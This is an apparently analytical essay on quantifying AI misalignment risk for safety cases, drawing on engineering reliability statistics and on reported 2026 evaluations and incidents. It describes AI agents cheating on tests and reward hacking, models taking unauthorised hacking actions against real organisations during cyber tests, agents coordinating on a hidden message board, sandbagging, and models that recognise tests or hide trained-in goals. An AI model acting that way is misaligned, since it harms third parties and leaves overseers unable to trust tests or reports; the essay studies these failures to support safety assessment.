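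AI developers usually can't run enough tests to show that a failure is extremely rare. Test sets tend to have hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. Developers can run 30,000 test jobs, and if an agent wrongly deletes files in none of them, that can support a claim that it does so in fewer than one job in 10,000. That rate is low enough when somebody can restore the files. Testing alone can't show that serious misbehavior is rare enough to meet a limit on the risk of catastrophe, unless most serious acts are very unlikely to cause one.

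### Forecasting from near misses

A simple count of failures doesn't show how likely each query is to cause one. A model might refuse a dangerous request during a test but comply once in 500 times if the tester kept sending it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They measure this probability for every query in a test, including those that seemed harmless, and use the highest values to predict the highest one in a much larger set of queries.

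Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and record temperatures, suggests that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-\beta}$$

where $C$ and $\beta$ are constants. Jones and colleagues estimate them from the ten riskiest queries in the test. With invented numbers, suppose that the riskiest query in 100 works 0.03% of the time and the riskiest in 1,000 works 1.8% of the time. The left-hand side has halved, from 8 to 4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase, the riskiest query in 10,000 will work 14% of the time, and the riskiest in 100,000 will work 37% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries in which nothing went wrong could therefore give warning of a serious problem at 100,000.

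The forecasts were fairly good. Jones and colleagues used 900 queries asking for help with dangerous chemicals or biological substances to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 queries, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. They also gave a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under many sets of instructions, and the average error was 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points when no instructions in the test had made the model favour the misaligned answer, which is when a developer would most need the forecast.

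A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is good enough for planning, but an error of that size can determine whether a system meets its risk budget. The experiments never went beyond a thousandfold increase in scale, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would mean running billions of queries. Measuring an elicitation probability can take hundreds of repeats of each episode, which requires little compute for a chat reply but a great deal for a ten-hour run.

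The method works best when bad behaviour becomes gradually more likely as queries get riskier. If a model behaves perfectly until it encounters one particular trigger, and then always misbehaves, tests without that trigger provide no trend to extrapolate.

### Rates in published tests

Measured rates of cheating are still far above $10^{-7}$. Gray Swan averages each model's rate over 25 scenarios. Among the 20 models on its list, these averages range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal. Rates can differ a lot between closely related models. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice the rate of Gemini 4 Neon.

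This kind of average can hide where the cheating happens. An agent that cheated in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%. A customer whose work resembled that scenario would see a 20% cheating rate, and everyone else would see none. Repeating a scenario improves the estimate of its cheating rate but doesn't test the agent on new kinds of task. Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample of real tasks, a model that never cheated in any of them might still cheat on as many as 11% of the kinds of task it is given in use.

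AISI found cheating in every model it tested for this behaviour. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, gives rates for five models, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60. Chance could easily explain that difference, so it is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 cheats more often. AISI saw no clear trend with capability and thinks that how a company trains a model has a large effect.

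Small changes to a prompt can affect how often a system misbehaves as much as a change of model can. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents not to cheat and gave them programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that only forbidden code could pass it. When the instructions included a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 did.

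Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, even in 84 cases where it could see that a teammate had got away with it. By the rule of three, its cheating rate in such cases is probably below 3.6%. In Gray Swan's test, it cheated in 4.1% of runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The two results don't conflict, because they come from different sets of tasks.

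### Choosing the denominator

In three incidents in the summer of 2026, serious misbehaviour by AI affected real systems, giving safety researchers evidence that is rarer than test scores. The incidents also show how easily an estimated rate of misbehaviour can change with the choice of denominator.

On 28 July, staff at AISI noticed unusual data leaving their systems during a routine cybersecurity test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

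Two days later, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, also during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of runs) in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. The search missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It also built a simulation of the exercise that Mythos 5 had been attempting, to see how often models would behave the same way.

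| What the tester counted | Episodes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful actions by Mythos 5 | Anthropic's simulated exercise | About 80% |
| Runs with unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 | 43 AISI runs | 21% |
| Runs with unsanctioned actions by any model | 122 AISI runs | 8% |
| The three incidents that Anthropic found first | 141,000 transcripts with possible internet access | 1 in 47,000 |
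| All four of Anthropic's incidents | 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 120 million |

The highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of nearly 100 million. The acts counted are not identical, but most of the gap comes from the denominators. The widest scan included training environments, tests unrelated to hacking, and the logs of helper agents. Its first stage searched for signs of internet access and flagged only 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, so a model probably had no chance to attack anyone in the rest. The numerator also depends on how incidents are counted, since one of the four incidents consisted of four separate runs against the same target.

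A safety case needs the rate for the mix of episodes that the model will meet in use. If $w_k$ is the share of episodes of kind $k$, and $p_k$ is the misbehaviour rate within that kind, the overall rate is

$$p = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

Suppose that one episode in 100,000 resembles the simulated exercise, and that the model misbehaves in 30% of such episodes and never in others. The overall rate is then three in a million, or 3,000 acts of misbehavior in a billion episodes. A developer using the widest scan's rate of one in 120 million would expect about eight.

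Some collections of incidents have no denominator. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents and rates 3.4% of them as severe. That figure is a share of the reports, and nobody knows how many episodes led to no report or how many users never reported a problem. The collection is a good source of acts to test for, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

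### Tests that don't resemble use

The rule of three accounts for chance in sampling, but not for a sample that leaves out situations the system will meet in use. In Anthropic's tests before the incidents, Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 and better than most earlier Claude models, and nothing in the results suggested that the incidents would happen. Anthropic acknowledges that it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and no solution within the permitted scope. More runs of the old tests wouldn't have helped, because none of them contained that situation.

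Tests can also make a model look worse than it would be in ordinary use. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. The 21% rate for Mythos 5 is therefore a poor estimate of how often it would misbehave for members of the public, who use models with the filters on and seldom ask them to break into networks. But AISI doesn't think the mistake fully explains the behavior, since agents sometimes went beyond the task even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

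Anthropic calls it an open research problem to build tests that give a representative picture of a system in use. Navaie goes further, arguing that the possible inputs to a general-purpose system are effectively unlimited, so no set of tests can "close the denominator". This seems too pessimistic for a narrow tool, because a tester needs only a fair sample of clean-up jobs, and last month's jobs are probably a good guide to next month's. The objection is stronger for a general model. Attackers adapt their requests to each new model, and people find new uses for models as they become more capable, so even a perfect sample of last year's episodes would be out of date.

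### Models that recognise a test

Even a good sample of real tasks may give a wrong estimate of how often a model misbehaves if the model can tell it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview considered the possibility that it was being tested in about 29% of test transcripts.

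Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other tests are informative, so a clean result gives a bound of

$$\frac{3}{(1-a)\,n}$$

With $a$ at 29%, the company that wanted 30 million clean episodes would need about 42 million, a manageable increase. If the model recognised 99% of its tests, the company would need three billion. If it recognised all of them, no number of clean tests would be evidence of how it behaves in use. Testers can only estimate $a$, from what a model writes or from signs inside it, and a model that hid its recognition of tests would make their estimate too low. The unrecognised tests may also be less likely to prompt misbehaviour.

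Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation and carried on with its attack, so suspecting a test did not make it behave well. To see whether that belief affected its behaviour, Anthropic edited the record of the run and let the model continue from various points. From one of these points, adding signs that the environment was real raised the share of continuations in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. The model dropped its planned route only when a line stated outright that the system was live on the public internet.

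What a model says about being in a test may be a poor guide to why it acts as it does. This makes the rates from Anthropic's simulated exercise hard to interpret. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, and in every case they had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. If they would refuse to do the same to a real system, 30% is far too high an estimate of how they would behave on one. If they would persuade themselves that a real system was simulated, as Mythos 5 did, the estimate could be about right.

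### Failures that spread

The summer's third incident was the attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attacking agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

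If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of joining, about 12 of the 1,200 would have joined, and the chance of 700 joining would have been less than 1 in 10^1000. The agents must have been influencing one another, responding to something they had in common, or both. This makes it hard to include the incident in a misbehaviour rate, because it could count as 700 failures in 1,200 episodes or as one failure in one test. The records were also unreliable; noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* says that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

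In Vaid's experiments, agents powered by one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate cheat successfully went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats in one experiment, 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating more, at least when the system hadn't already accepted the cheat.

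Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. A developer who had tested one agent at a time could not have known which problems would cause cheating to spread.

The AISI figures have a milder version of the same weakness. If the 43 runs of Mythos 5 were independent, nine failures would put the true rate between about 11% and 35%. But AISI notes that the cases came mostly from one agent's sustained activity, and that later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The failures were therefore not independent, and the range should be wider.

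Statisticians handle this by working out how many independent episodes a sample is worth. If every pair of episodes in a group of $n$ has correlation $\rho$, the group is worth

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent episodes. With a correlation of 0.5, a group of 1,200 agents tells a tester about as much as two agents that have nothing to do with each other.

Correlation between agents is most misleading when a test finds no misbehaviour. Suppose a company runs its agents in groups of 1,000. One group in 1,000 has an outbreak in which 60% of the agents misbehave, and the other groups have no misbehaviour. The average rate is 0.06%. A test of 100 groups, or 100,000 agents, has a 90% chance of finding no misbehaviour. A tester who treated the agents as independent would then put the rate below 0.003%, which is 20 times too low. A tester who counted groups instead would have only 100 observations,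 and the rule of three would give the much weaker but correct bound that at most 3% of groups have outbreaks.

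## Estimating the chance that a system is misaligned throughout

Tests can show that a fault is rare but not that it is absent. A developer who claims that a model has no hidden loyalty therefore needs to estimate the chance that the claim is wrong. In the earlier example of the doubtful system, which fails either in every episode or in none, this chance was 1%. Engineers have worked with such probabilities for safety-critical software since the 1990s, and some of their results also apply to AI.

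### A limit that doesn't rise with use

In this section, let $p$ be the probability that a system has a fault, and $q$ the rate at which the fault causes failures if it exists. The chance of at least one failure in $n$ episodes is

$$p\,\bigl(1-(1-q)^n\bigr)$$

The part in brackets is the chance that a faulty system fails at least once. It can't exceed 1, so the whole expression can't exceed $p$, however long the system runs. If $p$ is 1% and $q$ is one in 10,000, the chance of a failure is 0.01% over 100 episodes, 0.63% over 10,000, and just under 1% over a million. If the system were certain to have the fault, it would almost surely fail within a million episodes.

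*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) gives the example of a system that has to respond 10,000 times during its life. To be 90% sure that it never causes an accident, its makers could show either that it fails at most once in 100,000 responses or that there is a 90% chance it has no dangerous fault. The second claim would be enough even if the system worked ten times as long. It also carries over to a new customer who uses the system in the same range of situations, whereas a failure rate changes with how often each situation comes up. That would suit AI developers, who can't predict how customers will use a model. But a new tool or permission can put a model in situations the original claim didn't cover.

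The limit can hide a large risk, because a small chance of a very bad fault may add more risk than everything else combined. In a talk to safety engineers, Strigini (2025) supposed that 90% of new airliner models crash at most once in ten million flights, while the other 10% crash once in 100. A passenger who doesn't know which kind a new model is faces a crash risk of about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the bad 10%. Assessors sometimes get such judgements badly wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*.

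### A backup that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call a system perfect if it would never have a critical failure, however long it ran. The probability of perfection, $1-p$, is the chance that a system is perfect. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system had about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, and it was required to fail at most once in every 1,000 times it was needed. The backup was hardwired and much simpler, so one could plausibly claim that it had no design faults.

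As with separately written versions of a program, engineers can't simply multiply the failure rates of two ordinary systems. Littlewood and Rushby show that they can multiply the main system's failure rate, $p_A$, by the probability that the backup is imperfect, $p_B$:

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

Both systems can fail together only if the main system fails and the backup is imperfect. The proof conservatively assumes that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does. Whether the backup is imperfect does not change from one occasion to the next. So if the probabilities of main-system failure and backup imperfection are known, a failure of the main system gives no information about whether the backup is imperfect, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

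In practice, assessors have to estimate both probabilities, and one mistake can affect both estimates. If the engineers misunderstood what the reactor needed, they may have built the misunderstanding into both systems. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, study the same difficulty for a backup that is only "quasi-perfect". Littlewood and Rushby allow for it by adding a separate probability that a shared fault defeats both systems. In their example, the main system fails once in 1,000 times, the backup has a 1% chance of being imperfect, and the probability of a shared fault is one in 100,000:

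$$10^{-5} + 10^{-3}\times10^{-2} = 2\times10^{-5}$$

Shared faults account for half of this total, and improving either system separately wouldn't reduce that half. They can also be hard to foresee. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe although its other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfers couldn't send its commands. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the plane's warning system suppressed its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed.

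An AI agent with a simple filter has a similar structure. Suppose a shopping agent tries to overspend in one episode out of 1,000, and there is a 1% chance that its spending cap has a flaw. The chance that an episode ends in overspending is then at most 1 in 100,000, before allowing for shared faults. The cap has to be simple for this to work, since nobody could plausibly claim that a second language model was a perfect monitor. The agent also mustn't respond to flaws in the cap. An agent that probes the cap, and overspends only if it finds a flaw, might never try to overspend in tests with a flawless cap. Its attempts would depend on whether the cap was flawed, so the developer could no longer multiply the two probabilities and could only claim that the chance of overspending was at most 1%.

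### What clean operation adds

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system has no fault, and the system then completes a million episodes without failing. The chance that it fails in the next episode depends on how often a faulty version would fail, which the assessor doesn't know. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the starting beliefs that give the highest chance of failure, among those consistent with what the assessor claims to know. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that these worst-case beliefs put all of the remaining 10% on a single failure rate $q$.

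A system with that failure rate gets through $n$ episodes without failing with probability $(1-q)^n$. After $n$ clean episodes, the chance that the next one fails is

$$\frac{0.1\,q\,(1-q)^n}{0.9+0.1\,(1-q)^n}$$

The top is the probability that the system is faulty, survives $n$ episodes and then fails. The bottom is the probability that it survives $n$ episodes at all, with or without a fault. If $q$ were large, the system would almost certainly have failed already. If $q$ were tiny, it would be very unlikely to fail next time. The worst value is in between. To find it, let $x = nq$. For large $n$, $(1-q)^n$ is close to $e^{-x}$, and the expression becomes

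$$\frac{1}{n}\times\frac{x}{9e^{x}+1}$$

This is largest when $x$ is about 1.04, where the second fraction is about 0.039. After a million clean episodes, the worst fault is one that causes a failure about once in a million episodes, and the chance of failure in the next episode is at most about $4\times10^{-8}$. Someone who started with no opinion about the failure rate would put that chance at one in a million, about 25 times higher.

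The table applies the same method to longer periods and other starting beliefs. Each figure is the worst-case chance of at least one failure after a million clean episodes.

| Initial belief that there is no fault | Next episode | Next million | Next 10 million | Next 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.8\times10^{-7}$ | 17% | 40% | 48% |
| 90% | $3.9\times10^{-8}$ | 2.6% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
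| 99% | $3.7\times10^{-9}$ | 0.25% | 0.72% | 0.95% |

A clean record is most useful for predicting a similar amount of future use. An assessor who began with a 10% doubt about the system should still put the chance of a failure over the next 100 million episodes at close to 10%.

An assessor can easily choose starting beliefs that look cautious but aren't. For example, they might assume that a faulty system is equally likely to have any failure rate from 0 to 1, which averages to failing half the time. Such a system would almost certainly fail early in testing, so a clean test nearly rules it out. After a million clean episodes, the chance of failure in the next one would be about $10^{-13}$, roughly 350,000 times lower than the worst case.

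The calculation also assumes that the episodes are independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) find that this assumption can make estimates "extremely optimistic", and they derive limits that allow for doubt about it. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) extend the method by finding the worst-case answer across a collection of such calculations.

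A single failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this a strength because it matches what people do when a supposedly faultless product fails, which is to take it out of service and look for the fault. If they fix the fault, they have a new product and its assessor has to start again, as does the assessor of a retrained model.

### Using early operation to justify wider use

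*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses this method to decide how quickly to expand a fleet of driverless vehicles. Suppose the operators start 92% confident that the vehicles have no dangerous fault, and want 95% confidence that no accident will happen. Any period without accidents then justifies about five times as much further driving. A fleet of constant size that has run safely for two months could run for another ten.

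A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. If new vehicles enter service at a constant rate, a year without accidents justifies only about another year and a half of operation. In one example, operators run five vehicles for two years and then add ten a month, and the period for which they have enough confidence falls to ten months. If they add only three a month for the first year, that period never falls below about 15 months.

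The use of AI models can grow much more suddenly. Suppose a model completes a million clean episodes in a pilot, which justifies five million more. If its developer then releases it to customers who run a billion episodes a month, they will use up the five million in under four hours.

The method works only if the system and its use stay the same and early use is a fair sample of later use. Bishop and colleagues think a heavy truck in a mine could meet these conditions. They are more doubtful about cars on public roads, which face complicated situations and receive frequent updates. They also don't expect much confidence that controls relying heavily on machine learning have a failure rate of exactly zero. A simple safety monitor that brakes for obstacles is a better candidate.

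### When a misaligned system passes every test

All these calculations assume that a fault causes failures as often in tests as in use. A misaligned model that recognises tests would break this assumption. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, define testability as roughly the chance that a faulty program fails during testing. Let $t$ be the opposite, the chance that a misaligned system passes. If an aligned system always passes, Bayes' rule gives

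$$P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t+(1-p)}$$

Suppose that $p$ is 10% before the test. If a misaligned system has only a 0.1 chance of passing, a pass lowers the probability of misalignment to

$$\frac{0.1\times0.1}{0.1\times0.1+0.9}\approx1.1\%$$

If a misaligned system always passes, so that $t = 1$, the result is

$$\frac{0.1\times1}{0.1\times1+0.9}=10\%$$

and the test has told the developer nothing. Running it a million times wouldn't help. With the same 10% doubt, a million clean episodes gave a worst-case chance of failure of $4\times10^{-8}$ in the next episode. If the system was behaving well only because it was being tested, the chance of failure in its first real episode could be as high as 10%, about 2.5 million times higher.

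Developers don't know $t$, and it probably varies among misaligned systems. Suppose nine in ten misaligned systems are careless and have a 0.1 chance of passing each test, while the rest are deceptive and always pass. Passing one test lowers the probability that a system is misaligned from 10% to 2.1%. Passing more tests lowers it further, but never below 1.1%, because almost all the misaligned systems that still pass are deceptive.

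Navaie goes further, warning that "an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deceptive alignment". This is true only if misaligned systems pass more often than aligned ones. For example, an aligned model might fail 20% of the time by mistake, while a deceptive model might pass every time. A pass would then raise a 10% probability of misalignment to about 12%.

Early operation avoids part of this problem, because the work is real. But a model that is waiting for a better opportunity might behave well while it has little access, so its good record wouldn't show what it would do with more.

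### Audits of models with planted faults

Researchers can find out how often misaligned models escape detection by training models to misbehave in secret and asking auditors to identify the misbehaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues did this in *AuditBench* (2026) with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They taught some models with example conversations and others with invented documents describing the behaviour. They then trained all of them not to confess.

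The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each model and made ten guesses, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. Using chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used a helper model to write many different opening passages, which the suspect model continued as plain text. Across all the tools, the auditor succeeded only 22.2% of the time with the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and been penalised in training for confessing.

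The test behind these figures was easier than a real audit in one way, since the auditor knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. But better auditors might succeed more often. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective.

An audit must also avoid flagging sound models as misaligned. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read answers from a Llama model with no planted quirk. With one set of prompts, the auditor concluded only 8% of the time that the model had no hidden quirk. It typically reported a vague goal of maximising user engagement. With two other sets of prompts, it found no quirk about half the time.

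*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gave human auditors a harder problem: detecting models that sandbag, or hide an ability during a test. One team at AISI prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some models distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They had missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged the three models that did not sandbag. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

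Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore its full performance. This sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it couldn't reliably identify sandbaggers. But a developer could use it to remove sandbagging without knowing which models did it. Taylor and colleagues caution that models deliberately trained to sandbag may be easier to fix than models that start doing it on their own. The game involved few models and only one team of auditors, so it can't give a general detection rate.

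Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model is misaligned after an audit of this quality. If the starting probability is again 10%, and the audit detects 58% of misaligned models and never flags an aligned one, a clean result lowers the probability to 4.5%. At the 22.2% detection rate for the hardest models, a clean result lowers it only to 8.0%. If the audit detects 58% of misaligned models but also flags half of all aligned ones, a clean result lowers the probability to 8.5%, and a flag raises it only to 11.4%. This combination of rates is only an illustration because they come from different experiments, but it suggests that false alarms can make an audit uninformative as easily as missed detections can.

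### Evidence from inside the model

A deceptive model can choose its answers but may have less control over the internal activity that produces them. Interpretability, the study of that activity, could therefore lower $t$ even for a model that passes every behavioural test.

The results so far are modest. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditor sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's activity into patterns that people can often interpret. For one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, this raised the number of successful audits from one to eight out of 16. But the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 with tools that only sampled the model's text. On average, tools for examining a model's internals helped the auditor with the easiest models and made it slightly worse with models whose training had penalised confessions. An attempt to push models towards honesty backfired because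 they often admitted to misalignment that they didn't have.

Taylor and colleagues had some success with probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's activity. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model across many tasks, but they also flagged double negatives from models that weren't sandbagging.

Real misalignment may be harder to find than planted misalignment. Training a model on a narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly recognisable part of its activity, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. Misalignment that develops during ordinary training might be more spread out, so even the low detection rates in these experiments could overestimate the rates for real models.

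### Evidence from how the model was made

Audits and interpretability help people detect a fault that exists, while evidence about training helps them estimate $p$, the chance that the fault was there in the first place. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest basing this starting belief on the record of earlier products made in the same way and on the share of faults that a method of checking usually catches. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* develops the use of earlier similar systems as evidence.

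Suppose a company has made 20 models in much the same way and none turned out to have a dangerous secret goal. Someone who started with no opinion would put the chance that the next one has such a goal at one in 22, or about 4.5%. Few people would release a model on that basis if the goal could lead to a catastrophe. Even this figure assumes that the company would have noticed a secret goal in an earlier model, and that the new model is similar enough for the record to apply. Strigini and Povyakalo raise the same difficulties for ordinary software, where a long clean record doesn't prove that an old product had no faults.

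Anthropic's February 2026 risk report bases its prior expectations partly on experience with earlier models, training incentives, and the difficulty of producing "coherently or subtly misaligned research models". If researchers struggle to make such a model on purpose, it is probably less likely to appear by accident. *AuditBench* is some evidence that such models are easier to make, since 3,000 example conversations were enough to plant a hidden behaviour, but most of the behaviours planted were simple habits rather than long-term plans.

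Training incentives matter because a model rewarded for cheating may learn to cheat. After its models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause, but it found that biased reasoning had become less common across its released models. It thinks changes to the training environments were responsible, though this is still a hypothesis. If it's correct, studying which behaviors are rewarded in training could lower $p$ for later models.

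Without better evidence, people have to rely on judgement, as Hubinger did when he estimated the danger from each kind of training. Two people with very different starting beliefs could see the same clean audit and reasonably disagree about whether to release the model.

### No misalignment, or none of a severe kind?

Taken literally, the claim that today's leading models have no misalignment at all isn't believable, because one confirmed case of misbehaviour is enough to disprove it. AISI found cheating in every model it tested for cheating, and Lynch and colleagues found several other kinds of misbehaviour.

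A narrower claim is more plausible. Strigini and Povyakalo count only faults that would break a safety requirement, so software with a spelling mistake in a menu can still be fault-free. An AI developer could define a fault as a harmful goal that the model pursues consistently and in secret, and estimate separately how often the model cheats or is careless. Anthropic's claim that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in its models is similarly narrow. The limit $p$ then applies only to harm from severe misalignment, and the developer has to add the expected harm from everything else.

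The developer has to define "misaligned throughout" before looking for it. One person might say that the agents that attacked Hugging Face shared a secret goal, and another might call the attack a bad case of cheating. If a company can decide after each incident that it wasn't the severe kind, no incident will ever count against its claim.

A trained network also may not simply have or lack a secret goal. It might have a weak tendency that affects its behaviour only very rarely. Strigini and Povyakalo allow for nearly fault-free systems by replacing the failure rate of zero with a tiny one. For a reactor's shutdown system that must act 100 times in its life, a failure rate of one in a billion is effectively zero. At the same rate, a model that runs a billion episodes has a 63% chance of failing at least once. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a rate of one in 100 billion, and nobody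 could currently distinguish those two rates using an audit or training record.

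## Building the argument of the safety case

A developer has to connect a model's measured misbehaviour rate and its estimated chance of a hidden fault to a top claim, the statement that the safety case is meant to establish. Those two figures alone don't show that the model is safe to release. The wording of the top claim determines which evidence matters and what would disprove the claim.

### Three top claims

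Suppose a company wants to release the agent that clears the build cache. Its top claim could take any of these forms:

- "The model is aligned."
- "Serious misaligned acts occur at most at rate $r$ in use $U$."
- "Expected harm from misalignment is below $T$."

The claim "the model is aligned" uses the binary notion, so one confirmed misaligned act refutes it, however little damage the act did. Today's leading models all fail to meet that standard, so a company would have to narrow the claim, perhaps to "the model has no harmful goal that it pursues in secret". Proof of one such goal would refute the narrower claim, but a careless deletion wouldn't.

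A claim about a rate can be true even if some bad acts occur. Suppose $r$ is one in 10,000 and $U$ is the clean-up jobs that the company's own teams request. If the claim is true, the company should expect at most ten serious acts in 100,000 jobs, and 12 would not be surprising. If the jobs are also independent, the chance of 16 or more is just under 5%, so 16 would be good evidence against the claim. Bad acts involving hospital records would not contradict the claim, because that work is outside $U$.

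A claim about expected harm is hard to refute by observation. Suppose the only danger is a one in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that costs £1 billion. The expected harm is £1 million a year. If $T$ is £100,000, the claim is false, but the company has a 99.9% chance of getting through the year without an accident. A critic would have to challenge the inputs, for example by finding a route to harm that the company had missed. The claim can also become false without any change to the model, because doubling the number of episodes doubles the expected harm from scattered failures. Feakins and colleagues point out that an existential catastrophe seems to have infinite severity. If so, any chance of one, however small, puts expected harm above every possible $T$.

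However a developer words the claim, someone will ask how likely it is to be true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this to confidence in a weather forecast. A forecaster who predicts sun, and is right 19 times out of 20, can be 95% confident in the prediction. The 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is, so it could equally apply to a forecast of "a 30% chance of rain". Similarly, a developer could be 95% confident that a model's misbehaviour rate is below one in 10,000. A developer can usually be more confident in a weaker claim.

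### Inability, trustworthiness and deference

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts safety arguments into four types. An inability argument is that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that safeguards outside the model will prevent one. A trustworthiness argument is that the model will behave well even though it could do serious harm. A deference argument relies on the judgment of credible AI advisors that the model is safe.

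A model's inability to cause harm can support a claim about expected harm, but it is not evidence of alignment, because a weak model may have terrible goals. Arguments from inability also stop working as models improve. In the summer of 2026, agents broke into real organisations' systems during tests, so a developer could hardly argue now that leading models are unable to hack. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that control arguments will eventually fail too. Control arguments assume that human testers can find attacks at least as good as the model's own, which becomes hard to defend once the model is as skilled as human experts.

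The remaining argument is trustworthiness, where the notion of alignment matters most. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni and colleagues, 2024) examines the hardest version of this problem. A developer might argue that the model is too unskilled to scheme, or that its schemes couldn't do much damage. Once neither is true, the developer has to argue that the model won't scheme. According to *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, which draws on Balesni and colleagues, this means showing that harmful behaviour would be inconsistent with the model's learned goals, its training or its core alignment properties. Behavioural tests can't easily show this, for the same reasons that made it hard to estimate the chance of a hidden fault.

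Deferring to an AI advisor may be the only option once people can no longer follow the evidence themselves. But somebody then has to show that the advisor is honest and competent. If the company trained the advisor the same way as the model, one flaw in the training could affect both.

### A safety case built on debate

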